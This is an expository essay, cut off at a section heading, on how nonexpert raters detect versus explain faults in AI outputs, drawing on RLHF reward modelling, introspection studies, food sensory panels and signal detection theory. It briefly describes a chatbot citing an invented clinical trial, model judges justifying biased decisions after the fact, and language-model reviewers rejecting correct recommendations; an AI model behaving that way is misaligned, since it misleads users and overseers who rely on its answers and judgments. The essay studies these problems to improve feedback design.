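# Separating detection from diagnosis in human feedback for model training

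## Noticing a fault, explaining it, and how feedback trains a model

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human feedback, which they collect by asking people to judge the models' outputs. Many of these people are nonexpert raters, who have no specialist knowledge of the subject and no training in describing faults. They can give a verdict, which is an overall judgment such as a flag, a score or a choice between two outputs, and a stated reason, which is their explanation for that verdict. Whether the two deserve equal trust matters when designing a feedback process, because reasons take time to collect and a wrong one can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

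A rater can recognize that an answer is bad without identifying its main fault. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot replies in five paragraphs that the combination is harmless, citing a made-up clinical trial, including its authors and journal. A lay rater flags the answer as bad and types "too long" in the comment box.

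The rater has managed detection, which means judging that an output has a fault without having to say what the fault is. Localisation would mean pointing to where the fault lies in the output, here the sentence with the citation. Diagnosis would mean saying what the fault is and what causes it: the trial does not exist, and the model produced the reference with no source behind it. A remedy is a proposed repair. The comment implies that the answer should be shortened, but a developer who followed it could end up with two paragraphs that still cite the invented trial. A specialist, meaning a person trained in the subject matter or in classifying faults, would have been more likely to go straight to the citation.

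The rater may deserve less credit than this. Perhaps something about the citation seemed off, and length was the easiest complaint to put into words. Or perhaps the rater objected only to the length, and would have flagged a sound five-paragraph answer just as readily. The flag and the data that reaches the training process are the same in both cases.

### How choices train a reward model

The standard method for training a model on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs. Finally, they have the language model generate answers and adjust it towards those the reward model scores highly. The reward model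 is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number.

Raters do not normally provide that number. They see two answers and pick one, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the pick to the scores. In the form that *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives, each answer has a hidden score r, and

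P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose A is the ibuprofen answer with the invented trial and B is a shorter, sound answer. Early in training, the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, perhaps because A looks more authoritative. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(1), or about 0.73. The rater picks B, which the model had given a probability of only 0.27. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice, so it is 1.31. It would have been 0.31 if the rater had picked A. Training reduces the loss by raising B's score relative to A's. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute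 measure of quality.

The rater's stated reason, "too long", does not enter this calculation, so it has no direct effect on a reward model of this kind, whether it is right or wrong. Training uses only the two texts and the fact that B won. B has no invented trial and is also shorter than A, and a single comparison cannot show which difference mattered to the rater. The reward model has to infer what raters care about from many comparisons. If faulty answers in the data also tend to be long, the model could learn to penalise length and barely penalise invented citations.

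### Models that write critiques

A critique is a text, by a person or a model, that says what is good or bad about an output. A generative reward model writes a critique before its verdict instead of giving only a score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says such models are easier to interpret and handle unfamiliar data better. Their weakness is similar to the one in the ibuprofen case. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers commonly reward a generative reward model when its final choice matches the human label. With only two choices, the model can reach the right one through an unreliable critique, and training then reinforces both. A model that picked B because "A is too long" would get the full reward if the label was B. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the written reasoning of model judges often justifies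 a biased decision after the fact rather than causing it.

Critique-based oversight helps a person judge an output that they could not easily check alone by showing them critiques of it. A critic model might write that no journal by the name cited in the ibuprofen answer has published any such trial, and a lay rater could confirm this with a short search. The model diagnoses the fault, and the human still makes the final judgment. This arrangement is attractive if people are better at judging a specific criticism than at coming up with one. However, a fluent critique that names the wrong fault may persuade a rater who would have done better without it.

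### A preference is not a detected fault

Pairwise choices are convenient for training, but they do not measure whether a rater has noticed a fault. If both answers are sound, the rater still has to pick one, and the choice may reflect a taste for a certain tone, or very little at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give generic greetings and routine factual replies as examples of content that offers no basis for a preference, although raters must rate it anyway. Some set-ups reduce this problem by allowing ties, an option that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. The problem also affects some comparisons more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices are a reasonable measure when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons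 with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

Even when one answer is clearly better, the rater may prefer the faulty one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and citing an invented trial with named authors can make an answer sound confident. Pairwise choice can also hardly register a fault that both answers share. If both cite the same invented trial, a rater may spot it at once but have nowhere to record it, because the same penalty on both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged.

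Detection, unlike preference, has a right answer. Once someone has independently established which outputs are faulty, developers can compute a hit rate (the share of faulty outputs that raters flag) and a false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs that raters flag). They need both rates because a rater who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but doesn't help them distinguish faulty outputs from sound ones.

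### Why psychologists doubt stated reasons

A classic social psychology study gives reason not to take people's stated reasons at face value. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a small study, presented to the public as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the one they thought was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why they chose as they did, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had played any part when the interviewer raised it directly. The researchers found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence choices with the smell of the stockings.

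They argue that people who give a reason for a decision are judging what would plausibly cause that sort of decision, rather than remembering how they made it. Knit and weave are plausible reasons for liking stockings, but position on the table is not. If so, outsiders who know only a bare description of a situation should give much the same reasons as the people who were in it.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Participants read a long file on a woman who wanted to work as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged her on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each judgment. For intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the measured effects of the details. For liking, sympathy and flexibility,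 the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Observers who never saw the file did about as well on every quality, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. So even the accurate reports were no evidence that participants had privileged access to how they made their judgments. Participants and observers could both draw on their culture's fairly good theory of what makes a person seem intelligent.

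People who cite this work against stated reasons sometimes omit its qualification. Nisbett and Wilson held that people's reports will be accurate when the real influence is salient and a plausible cause of the response, and there are few other plausible causes. For example, a person who dislikes a stranger for having just hit them will correctly give that as the reason. They extended the point to people with formal training, such as car mechanics, who can describe the rules they learned to apply. The condition that there be few other plausible causes looks hard to meet in AI feedback, because a chatbot's answer has a length, tone, layout and degree of caution, all of which are easy to notice and reasonable to complain about.

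In 1978 Smith and Miller objected in the same journal that the thesis was unfalsifiable as stated, and that some of the studies behind it used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalyzed the job-application data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They proposed that researchers ask when people have such access instead of whether they have it. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the original review was selective and that its data could reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study tests whether people know what caused their decision, which is different from whether they can observe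 themselves deciding. This distinction may rescue introspection as a philosophical matter, but it helps a developer less, because a developer needs the kind of knowledge the study tests, namely what in the output caused the verdict.

The strongest recent evidence that people can accurately report how they make choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, who ran five studies with 1,144 participants. People made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from their choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and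 earned a bonus for accuracy, did much worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people merely apply common theories to themselves. Decision scientists who had only a description of the homes task expected a correlation of about 0.44.

These results are evidence against the view that stated reasons are always invented. However, the conditions made accurate reporting easier. The experimenters named the nine attributes, varied them openly and told participants at the outset to pay attention to how they were choosing. A rater reading five paragraphs of medical prose gets no list of possible faults, and a made-up trial looks just like a real one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, has already extended the older doubts about stated reasons to AI feedback, with raters who defended answers they had not chosen.

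Neither side of this debate settles how to treat feedback on AI outputs. In the stockings study, no pair was the best, so the verdicts were no better than the reasons, and the study cannot show that people detect well and explain badly. A reason can also be wrong in two ways. It can misreport what moved the rater, which is the failure Nisbett and Wilson studied, or it can misdescribe the output. The rater who wrote "too long" may have correctly reported what irritated them but missed the fault that could hurt a patient.

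### Four claims to test

The idea that verdicts deserve more trust than explanations combines several claims. It helps to state them separately, because evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

1. Nonexperts notice faults. On outputs whose faults someone has independently established, their hit rate should be well above their false-alarm rate. If they flag sound answers nearly as often as faulty ones, there is no reliable verdict to protect from a bad explanation.

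2. Their reasons are less accurate than their verdicts. One check compares the reason with the known fault. Another is an edit test: change only the feature that the reason names, then collect fresh verdicts to see whether they change. If shorter versions of the ibuprofen answer draw just as many flags, length was not the trouble. The comparison has to allow for guessing, because a coin toss gets a two-way choice right half the time and almost never produces a correct diagnosis.

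3. Asking for reasons can change verdicts. A rater who must write something down may drift towards whatever is easiest to write about. Assigning raters at random to explain or not to explain, and comparing their verdicts, would show whether this happens and whether it does harm.

4. Reasons still carry information that verdicts lack. This can be true even if reasons are often wrong. A flag covers the whole answer, while a comment that is right one time in three may still narrow the search, and the test is whether developers who use the reasons end up with better models than those who use the verdicts alone.

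## Choosing who answers which question: lessons from food panels

Food companies also rely on people who may dislike a product but can't say what is wrong with it. Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive products through taste, smell, touch and sight, have argued for decades about whom to ask which question. Traditionally, they divide the questions into two kinds and ask different people each kind.

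Hedonic tests measure how much people like a product. Companies run them with the product's regular consumers, who score each sample or pick a favourite. Analytical tests measure the product's characteristics, and the traditional rule is to use only a small panel of selected and trained assessors for them. Ares and Varela (2017), in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, call this matching of tests to people one of the field's central dogmas.

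This division of work only loosely resembles the arrangement an AI developer might want, with ordinary people noticing that something is wrong and specialists working out what. Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* that the analytical side covers both describing products and telling them apart.

The triangle test is a common way to find out whether people can tell two products apart. A taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Someone who notices no difference will still be right a third of the time, so if 30 tasters were all guessing, about 10 would be expected to answer correctly. The chance of 15 or more doing so would be only about 4%. The taster does not have to say what the difference is, which makes this the nearest thing in food testing to detection without diagnosis.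 Yet laboratories traditionally give the test to trained panels, and some use it to choose the panel members. A correct answer also doesn't show that the odd sample has a fault, since a taster may pick out the odd sauce and like it best.

The "A, not-A" test, another difference test, is closer to what an AI rater does when flagging a single answer. People first get to know one product and then say whether each new sample is the same. Ares and Varela think this resembles ordinary life more than the triangle test does, because shoppers compare what they are eating with their memory of the last packet. A rater who sees one chatbot answer can likewise compare it only with a remembered idea of a good answer.

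### How a trained panel learns to describe

Descriptive analysis is the standard method for describing products. Heymann, King and Hopfer, in *Classical Descriptive Analysis*, recommend a panel of 8 to 12 people, or more if the products differ only subtly. They do little screening because, in over 30 years of running panels, they have found that nearly any motivated person can learn the job. Other researchers are more selective. Ares and Varela cite an estimate that 30% of volunteers fall short of the minimum sensitivity and reliability.

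Heymann and colleagues also find that professional wine judges, coffee tasters and dairy judges are often harder to train than novices, presumably because their own vocabulary and habit of grading quality interfere with training. Expertise in a product doesn't guarantee skill in describing it on a common scale.

In the first training session, panellists taste two or three samples that differ as much as possible, and each silently lists the attributes that set them apart. The panel leader collects the lists on a board and groups similar words. The leader must be able to make a reference standard for each term, meaning a physical sample that shows what the word refers to. "Green vegetable" meets this requirement, but "yummy" fails because it expresses an opinion, and "complexity" fails because nobody could make a sample that demonstrates it.

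When panellists smell the standards, they often discover that they have been using words differently. On one red wine panel, most people smelled blackberry jam and one insisted on violets. When the leader produced samples of both, he realised that the smell he had been calling violets was blackberry jam. On another panel, several people agreed that a wine smelled woody, but when the leader soaked oak chips in wine, they argued because some of them had meant the debris on a forest floor. The panel replaced the word with two terms, "oak" and "mushroom".

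Even after panellists agree on a word, it can take work to settle exactly what they mean by it. When a Chardonnay panel wanted a standard for "apple", the leader prepared nine candidates, and panellists scored each from 1 (exactly what they meant) to 9 (nothing like it). Chopped Granny Smith in wine scored best, with a median of 1.5, while a similar recipe with about two-thirds as much apple scored 6.5.

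The panellists then have to show that they can use the words. Before every session, they receive the standards under three-digit codes and match each to its name, so the leader can spot a sudden drop in someone's accuracy. They also score some of the products, usually three times each. The leader runs an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between products with the scatter in repeated scores for the same product. A panellist whose scores for one wine vary as much as their scores for different wines is adding noise. The score sheet also includes a line marked "Other", because without it panellists tend to record anything missing from the list under one of the listed attributes, which is called dumping.

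Published studies often give little sign of this care. Djekic and colleagues reviewed 179 trained panels in 16 food science journals, leaving out the two specialist sensory journals because their methods sections are better. About two-thirds of the panels had 8 to 12 members, but only around 20% of the papers said how long the initial training lasted, and only around 12% reported validating it. Ares and Varela describe company panels of employees who treat tasting as their lowest priority. Calling a panel "trained" tells readers little about its ability unless someone has tested it, and the same is presumably true of calling AI raters "expert".

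### Why trained panels do not measure liking

Training makes a panel unsuitable for judging how much people will like a product. Panellists spend weeks learning to set aside their preferences and assess each attribute separately, whereas consumers respond to the product as a whole. A panel of ten is also too small to represent a market. UC Davis' *Study compares wine preferences, perceptions* (2014) reports that consumers' likes varied more widely than those of expert tasters and competition judges in an evaluation of 27 wines. Even so, 15% of the papers that Djekic and colleagues reviewed used hedonic tests typical of consumer studies.

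A trained panel can also overlook what matters to consumers. Ares and Varela point out that panels may drop an attribute from the score sheet because it is equally strong in every sample, or barely noticeable, even though it may determine whether people accept or reject the product. They illustrate a related problem with espresso. Two machines can brew the same coffee with a different crema, the foam on top, and the feel of the foam can make one cup seem much more bitter. A consumer might reject that cup as too bitter, while a trained panel, able to separate bitterness from mouthfeel, could find no difference in bitterness. If the laboratory pooled the coffee in a thermos to keep the samples uniform, the crema would disappear before anyone tasted it.

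The consumer in this example is right that something is wrong and accurately reports how the coffee tastes, but a company that responded by changing the beans would be fixing the wrong thing. The panel, despite its better vocabulary, would have reported no problem.

### Can consumers describe products?

The traditional rule also says that consumers cannot do analytical work. Moskowitz (1996), in *Experts versus Consumers*, challenged this by having experts and consumers rate the same attributes of 37 sauces. The two sets of ratings correlated highly across the sauces, and Moskowitz concluded that consumers can validly rate sensory attributes. Dugle and Hough published strong criticisms over the next two years, and the argument has continued since.

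The result supports a narrower conclusion. The consumers rated attributes that the researcher had already named, so the study did not test whether they could find the right words themselves. The high correlation across 37 products shows that the two groups ranked them in roughly the same order, but they could have done so while missing small differences between similar sauces.

Two decades later, Ares and Varela reviewed the evidence and mostly sided with consumers. Some studies they cite found that training improves people's ability to tell samples apart, but many others found no advantage, including two in which trained and untrained people could detect equally faint smells. They conclude that much of trained assessors' advantage comes from knowing the test procedures and being better at putting perceptions into words. A short familiarisation step can improve consumers' performance, and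 in descriptive training the first few sessions bring the largest gains.

Much of the case for asking consumers rests on their average scores. In a study of vanilla milk desserts that Ares and Varela describe, the great majority of consumers could not show on a plain intensity scale how the desserts differed in texture, and they disagreed widely over words such as "creaminess". Their average scores still showed the same significant differences as a trained panel's. A company would have learned about as much from a large group of these consumers as from the panel, but very little from any one of them.

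Ares and Varela recommend giving consumers tasks that do not depend on a shared scale. In a check-all-that-apply question, people tick the words that fit a product. In sorting, they group similar products and need no words until the groups are complete. The review cites several studies in which these methods gave results comparable to descriptive analysis by trained panels. *Comparison of three sensory profiling methods* found that consumers gave very similar pictures of how products differed whether they ticked words, ticked words and rated their intensity, or did Napping, in which they place similar products close together on a sheet. The similarity coefficients ran from 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that the results do not depend on the method, though all three methods could miss the same differences.

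The response format affects how many attributes people report. In a small experiment with bean snacks, described in *Exploring sensory profiling with rate-all-that-apply*, van Stokkom, Benguedda and colleagues (2025) gave separate groups of 18 or 19 consumers the same 24 attributes in different formats. People who only ticked the attributes they found selected about 12 or 13 per snack, while those who could mark each one as low, medium or high selected about 18 or 19. A likely explanation is that people tick what stands out most, but report anything they can find when "low" is an option. The form may therefore affect the length of a rater's list of complaints as much as the product does.

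Training has another limit, which matters for any product that keeps changing. Abdi, Valentin and Chollet (2005), in *Do trained assessors generalize their knowledge to new stimuli?*, spent two years training people to describe beer flavours and then compared them with novices. The trained assessors were better at telling apart the beers they had learned, but no better with new ones. On a matching task, which drew on what they had learned about describing beer, they beat the novices with both learned and new beers. Training seems to have helped them describe beer in general, but to have improved their ability to tell beers apart only for the beers they knew.

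Ares and Varela still want trained panels for some work. They expect these panels to do better with subtle differences, and they doubt that consumers could ever replace them in quality control. Some consumers miss defects, and others like the defects they taste. In one olive oil study they cite, most consumers liked oil more when it had fusty, musty and rancid notes, which experts count as defects. Ares and Varela also accept that developers may find a trained panel's data easier to act on, because a consumer's description is hard to turn into a change in the recipe.

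Ares and Varela's review drew six published commentaries, including Symoneaux's *Trained panelists versus consumers for sensory description* (2017). In *Authors’ reply to commentaries on Ares and Varela* (2017), they said they were pleased to have fuelled the debate. This is a little odd, because their review had declared the debate over on the grounds that sensory scientists increasingly accept that consumers can do analytical work.

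### Finding likely causes without asking for them

Companies can use both groups through preference mapping, which combines a trained panel's description of several products with how much consumers like the same products. The consumers don't have to explain their preferences. DLG (2016), a German agricultural society, notes that the combination can reveal which characteristics lead consumers to accept or reject a product.

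Suppose a company has four coffees. A trained panel scores their bitterness, and a separate group of consumers scores how much they like each one.

| Coffee | Panel's bitterness score | Consumers' mean liking | Liking predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| B | 4 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| C | 6 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| D | 8 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The average bitterness is 5 and the average liking is 5.5. To fit a straight line, the analyst multiplies each coffee's distance from the first average by its distance from the second, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared bitterness distances:

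slope = [(−3)(1.5) + (−1)(1) + (1)(−0.5) + (3)(−2)] / (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = −12 / 20 = −0.6

The fitted line is liking = 8.5 − 0.6 × bitterness, so each extra point of bitterness goes with 0.6 points less liking. The line fits closely, but the observed liking scores fall by only 0.5 between coffees A and B and by 1.5 at each later step. Consumers may hardly mind mild bitterness, in which case a company with coffee B would gain little by making it less bitter.

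The average can also hide disagreement. If half the consumers had a slope of −1.6 and the other half a slope of +0.4, the overall slope would still be −0.6, but a less bitter coffee would please the first group and disappoint the second. So analysts often plot individual consumers as well as the average. They also use many attributes at once, usually compressing them into a map with two or three dimensions.

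A slope of −0.6 does not prove that bitterness causes the dislike. The more bitter coffees may also be darker roasts with a burnt smell, and consumers may dislike the smell instead. With only four products, many attributes could correlate this strongly with liking by chance. The method is also limited to the attributes the panel measured. In the espresso example, the panel gives both cups the same bitterness score, so bitterness cannot explain the difference in liking. If nobody scored the crema, the map cannot show the real cause.

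In penalty analysis, consumers score how much they like a product, then rate an attribute such as sweetness as "too little", "just about right" or "too much". The analyst compares the liking scores of people who complained about the attribute with those of people who found it just right.

Suppose 100 people try a lemonade. Sixty find the sweetness just right and give the drink an average score of 7.0, while 40 find it too sweet and give it 5.5. The penalty is the gap of 1.5 points. Multiplying it by the share of people who complained gives a weighted penalty of 0.40 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is how far the overall average of 6.4 falls below the 7.0 the drink would have scored if everyone had liked it as much as the satisfied group. The weighting helps a company set priorities. If 10 people found the drink too fizzy and liked it 3 points less, the weighted penalty would be only 0.3, even though the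 gap in scores was twice as large.

Both examples happen to produce the figure 0.6, but the numbers mean different things. The coffee slope is the change in liking for each point of bitterness on the panel's scale. The lemonade figure is the total change in liking, in points, associated with one complaint about one product.

Penalty analysis does not prove a cause either, and the previous section's doubts about stated reasons also apply here. The same person supplies both the liking score and the complaint, so the dislike may cause the complaint. Someone who dislikes the lemonade because of an odd aftertaste may look for something to blame and tick "too sweet". Most of the 40 may be people who dislike sweet drinks in general. Or the drink may lack acid, which makes an ordinary amount of sugar seem excessive, and the remedy would be more lemon. The share of people who complain can also depend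 on the form. When van Stokkom and colleagues had people rate each attribute's intensity first, the share of "too little" answers rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. Asking about attributes can also shift the liking scores.

Either method can give a company a shortlist of possible causes. To find out whether sugar is the cause, the company would need to run an edit test, serving the original lemonade and a less sugary version blind to new people.

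### Dividing the work among AI raters

Some of this applies fairly directly to AI feedback. A developer who wants to know whether users will like a chatbot's tone or find its answers easy to follow is better off asking a large number of users about the whole answer. A dozen specialists who have spent weeks classifying errors are a poor substitute, for the same reasons that a trained panel is a poor judge of whether consumers will like a food.

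A small group with a shared vocabulary is better for describing faults. The group would need terms with reference examples, as the wine panel did. "Cites a source that does not exist" works as a term because a trainer can show raters an answer that does so and one that does not. "Unhelpful" works less well because, like "yummy", it expresses a reaction more than it describes a fault. Two raters who both write "misleading" may have different faults in mind, like the panellists who agreed on "woody". A developer who only counts words in a comment box may therefore see agreement where there is none. Coded examples mixed into the work would show whether raters still apply the terms correctly, and an "Other" option would reduce dumping by giving raters a place to record faults that the list omits.

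The developer can then connect the two groups' answers without asking users for causes. Specialists label the features of a set of responses, users give verdicts on the same responses, and a regression estimates which features go with bad verdicts. Like a preference map, the regression can include only features that someone thought to label.

The arrangement should let nonexperts report problems the specialists are not looking for. AI developers change their models often, and a new model may make unfamiliar mistakes. If raters are like the beer assessors, people trained on last year's faults may be no better than novices at noticing new ones, although they should still be better at describing them. The espresso example also suggests showing specialists what the user saw, including the layout and the earlier conversation, because a cleaned-up extract may omit what bothered the user.

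Averaging over many raters is harder with chatbots than with food. A food company can serve one sauce to a hundred people, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and a developer may be able to afford only a few raters for each. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.2 for the average of 100 independent scores and about 1.2 for the average of three. The finding that consumers describe products well as a group is therefore weak evidence that a single rater's comment on a single answer can be trusted. It is stronger evidence for trusting comments pooled over many similar answers, for example when a developer compares two versions of a model.

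The analogy doesn't hold for factual correctness. A company can find out whether people like a sauce by asking them, and if most people like an oil with a rancid note, a company that only wants to sell oil might reasonably leave the note in. The chatbot's claim that ibuprofen is safe with a blood-pressure drug is true or false whatever users think of it, and their approval would not make the cited trial real. Adding more raters reduces random errors, but not an error they all share, such as trusting an answer because it names a journal.

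The food studies also compared consumers with trained panels on qualities that both could taste. To a lay reader, an invented citation may look no different from a real one, so the success of consumer panels is little evidence of whether nonexpert raters will notice one. To find out, a developer has to measure the raters' hit and false-alarm rates.

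## Measuring whether raters notice faults

Usability researchers, who study how easily people can use software, have similarly asked whether ordinary users can notice and report their own difficulties. If users could, specialists would not have to watch them work in a laboratory, which is the traditional method and is slow and expensive.

Castillo and Hartson (2007), in *Trusting Remote Users… Can They Identify Problems Without Involving Usability Experts?*, tested this with 24 students from outside computer science. The study comes from Castillo's master's thesis, *The User-Reported Critical Incident Method for Remote Usability Evaluation* (1997). The students were asked to report critical incidents, which are moments in a task that reveal something significant about the software, usually a problem to fix. They got a five-minute overview and 20 minutes of practice, and half of them also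 watched a video with more examples. Each student then did the same six searches on the Internet Movie Database and clicked a button to report anything that went wrong. The experimenters then reviewed the videotapes of all 24 sessions twice and made their own list of incidents.

The experimenters found 97 incidents. The students had reported 66 of them (68%), plus 8 that the experimenters could not see on the tapes. Castillo and Hartson report that students caught 77% of medium- and high-severity incidents (40 of 52) but 33% of low-severity ones (15 of 45).

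These severity counts add up to 55, not 66. Students and experimenters also agreed on the severity of 55 of the shared incidents, so the breakdown may leave out the 11 on which they disagreed. Elsewhere, Castillo and Hartson say that 26 of the 31 missed incidents were of low severity, which would mean the students caught 47 of the 52 more serious ones (90%). Either way, most of the incidents the students missed were minor.

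Castillo and Hartson called the study exploratory and ran no significance tests. They judged misses against their own list of problems, so a problem that neither they nor the students noticed does not count as a miss. They also had no way to count the moments when nothing was wrong and a student correctly stayed silent, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. People who cannot find a film know that something has gone wrong, whereas someone who reads the ibuprofen answer may not.

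### Problems that users do not report

A later comparison was less encouraging. In *Let Your Users Do the Testing*, Bruun, Gull and colleagues (2009) gave 40 students nine tasks in the email program Thunderbird. Ten worked in a laboratory, thinking aloud. The other 30 worked at home and reported problems, ten through an incident form, ten through an online forum and ten through a diary. Three evaluators turned all the material into lists of problems.

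| Method | Problems found (of 62) | Critical problems found (of 21) | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 46 | 20 | 61 |
| Incident form | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Forum | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Diary | 29 | 11 | 19 |

The incident form took about an eighth as much work as the laboratory. It revealed less than a third as many problems, but half as many critical ones. Finding each critical problem took about 50 minutes of staff time with the form and three hours in the laboratory. Together, the three home methods found 16 of the 21 critical problems.

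Earlier studies of incident reporting had found that users identified between 37% and 76% of the problems on the standard list. Bruun and colleagues found only 28% and suspected that training explained the gap, because their students received only written instructions. A follow-up experiment in *Developer Driven and User Driven Usability Evaluations* (Bruun, 2013) supports the idea that instructions matter. Students who saw examples of usability problems found 29 on a university website, while those who read a definition found 17. Working at home may matter less, since people reporting remotely in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Applying the Critical Incident Technique* (Thompson, 1999) differed from those reporting in a laboratory on only one measure.

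In a laboratory, observers can also see people struggle with things they never mention. Akers, Simpson and colleagues (2009), in *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems*, tried to get this benefit without observers. They had 35 people spend 15 minutes building a model of a bridge or a room in SketchUp, a 3D drawing program. The software logged every time someone undid or erased something, and participants could also click a button to report an issue. Afterwards, participants watched 20-second clips of their screens around each of these events and explained to a partner what had happened. From the clips and commentary, a researcher extracted 95 distinct problems.

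Undo and erase events revealed 74 of the 95 problems and 23 of the 25 severe ones (92%). Participants did not report several of the severe problems themselves. Akers and colleagues asked people why they had not reported a problem, and 52 answers gave a reason. In 30, people blamed themselves instead of the software, although the experimenters had repeatedly told them not to. In 16 they thought the problem too minor, and in 6 they forgot. The researchers were careful not to assume that these reasons were accurate, but if they were, the participants had noticed the problems without reporting them.

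The list of 95 includes only problems that came up through an undo, an erasure or a report, so the 92% is not a share of all severe problems. A single researcher made the list. Of the 324 usable clips, 64 showed no problem, nearly always because someone had erased something for an innocent reason, such as tidying up a guide line.

Still, the study shows that behaviour can reveal faults that nobody reports. A chatbot user who asks the same question three times in different words, or deletes half of a drafted email, may have found a fault without flagging it. Developers would have to check such signals for false alarms, since a user may ask for a second poem out of curiosity. Akers and colleagues gave everyone a fixed goal so that an undo would rarely mean a change of mind, but chatbot users can change their goals at any time. Behaviour also won't reveal a fault the user hasn't noticed, since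 someone who believes the ibuprofen answer will take the pills without asking again.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Suppose a rater checks 1,000 answers, and specialists have already established that 50 are faulty. The rater has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so they flag 40 of the 50 faulty answers and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. The rater is fairly good, but sound answers outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags.

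Overall accuracy would be misleading for this rater, who judges 895 answers correctly, while someone who never flags anything gets 950 right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy can also hide a change in how much evidence people require before they act.

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a rater can tell faulty answers from sound ones and how readily they flag answers. It assumes that each answer arouses some level of suspicion, and that these levels form a bell curve for sound answers and another of the same width, further up the scale, for faulty ones. The rater flags every answer whose level exceeds a threshold called the response criterion. The rater's sensitivity, or d′ (d-prime), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019)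 explains, a person with a d′ of 0 cannot tell faulty answers from sound ones.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the formulas for a test of how well people check AI-assisted work. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the curve below it. For the rater above, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1. The criterion, c, is 0.22. A value of 0 would put the threshold halfway between the two peaks, and a positive value means that the rater is somewhat reluctant to flag.

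The same rater could produce very different results by moving the threshold. If they flagged answers at the slightest doubt, they might catch 47 of the 50 faults but also flag 293 sound answers. If they waited until they were nearly sure, they might catch 27 faults and flag 22 sound answers. In both cases d′ is still 2.1. A developer who counted only the faults caught would mistake the rater with the lower threshold for the better one, so Peh and colleagues warn that scoring only hits rewards raters for being suspicious.

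Chen, Zheng and colleagues found a large shift of this kind in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), although their reviewers were language models rather than people. Five models checked recommendations that came with an account of how another AI had supposedly verified them. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however detailed the account was. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

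The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. In the rule that Peh and colleagues give, the rater should flag an answer if its level of suspicion is at least β times as common among faulty answers as among sound ones. In simplified form,

β = (share of sound answers / share of faulty answers) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Here the first fraction is 19. The example rater's threshold corresponds to a β of about 1.6, which is the best choice if missing a fault is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be too low for invented medical evidence, where the developer should want the rater to flag more, and it is far too high for clumsy phrasing.

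Real raters may do worse than this one. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. At the same overall rates, they would produce 22 true flags and 95 false ones on the 1,000 answers, so only 19% of their flags would be correct.

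### Requiring two flags

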